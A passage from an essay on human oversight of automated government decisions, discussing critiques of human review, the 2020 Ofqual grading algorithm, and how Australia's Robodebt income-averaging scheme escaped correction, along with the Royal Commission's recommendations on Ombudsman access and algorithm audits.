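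They also distinguish three levels of ambition. The easiest is for a person to take over when the system reaches its limits. Catching errors in ordinary outputs is harder, and getting better results from the person and the system together than from either alone is harder still. Much of Green's evidence concerns the two harder tasks, so it is less relevant to whether a person can take over an unusual claim. However, EDPS notes that systems often don't detect when a case is beyond them, or have no way to pass it to a person.

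The European Data Protection Supervisor says that effective review requires a reviewer with a way to intervene, the information to judge the decision, the freedom to overrule it, and the intention to protect the people affected. The freedom to overrule was missing in the 2020 English exam scandal, when the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements.

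The paper also recommends safeguards, called institutionalised distrust, in case overseers are mistaken or self-interested. Some affect overseers' incentives, for example by limiting their terms or making them answerable in court. Others add information, for example by having several people judge a case or publishing the results of tests of human oversight. Neither kind fully solves the problem, since a new complaints manager would still hear only from people who complain.

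The disagreement with Green is narrower than it appears, since he doesn't want agencies to let algorithms run alone either. He wants them to assume that human review is ineffective until tests show otherwise. That assumption is right when an agency is deciding whether to buy a system, because otherwise the agency could justify buying any system by adding a reviewer. It is a weaker reason to remove reviewers from a system already in use, especially if a wrong decision is hard to undo and the reviewer can get evidence that the system lacks.

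### What went wrong with Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed both among the staff who handled the debts and in the reports to the people overseeing them. Between 2016 and 2019, the government compared the income benefit claimants had declared with tax office records, and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Claimants declared their income every fortnight, but the tax records often covered a whole year, so the system divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights.

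Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly declared no earnings while on benefits for the second half. Her average over 26 fortnights was A$1,000, so the system would treat her as having failed to declare A$1,000 every fortnight and owing money. This error was a bias because it affected people with uneven incomes in a predictable direction. Staff who looked only at the average could not have noticed it.

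Staff were formally responsible for checking the debts and could overrule the system. According to EDPS, many processed the debts without a proper review because internal policies and performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Training staff to recognise automation bias would have done little while those targets discouraged them from overruling the system.

In 2014, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in early 2017. The Ombudsman's report criticised how the scheme treated people but did not resolve whether it was legal, and ministers later cited the report to defend it. In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, concluded that the two departments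 responsible for the scheme had misled the Ombudsman and impeded the investigation.

An investigator who relies on the department under investigation for documents is in the same position as the official who relies on her complaints unit. The department decides what to hand over, and it knows what the investigator is looking for. The Ombudsman's report then spread the departments' account with the authority of an independent body.

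The Commission made several recommendations about this relationship, including a legal duty on heads of departments to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman, with a matching duty on their staff. This mainly changes who is answerable. As with the complaints manager, the more a department stands to lose from exposure, the smaller the chance of exposure needed to deter it from hiding documents. But a duty to help doesn't itself expose hidden documents, and an Ombudsman who sees only what the department sends may have almost no chance of finding what it left out.

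The Commission also wanted the Ombudsman to log communications with departments during an investigation, and each department's legal division to oversee the department's replies to the Ombudsman. The log would help show afterwards who had said what, and might reveal unanswered requests. Oversight by the legal division could get legal advice disclosed if the lawyers insisted on it. But they work for the department, so the Ombudsman would have no independent way to tell whether they had insisted.

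Two further recommendations would change what overseers learn. The Commission proposed that agencies make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit these systems. An expert who read the averaging rule could have tested it on a person with uneven earnings and found the fault without the department's help. An auditor could have found the fault and estimated how many people it affected by comparing a random sample of debts with those people's payslips.
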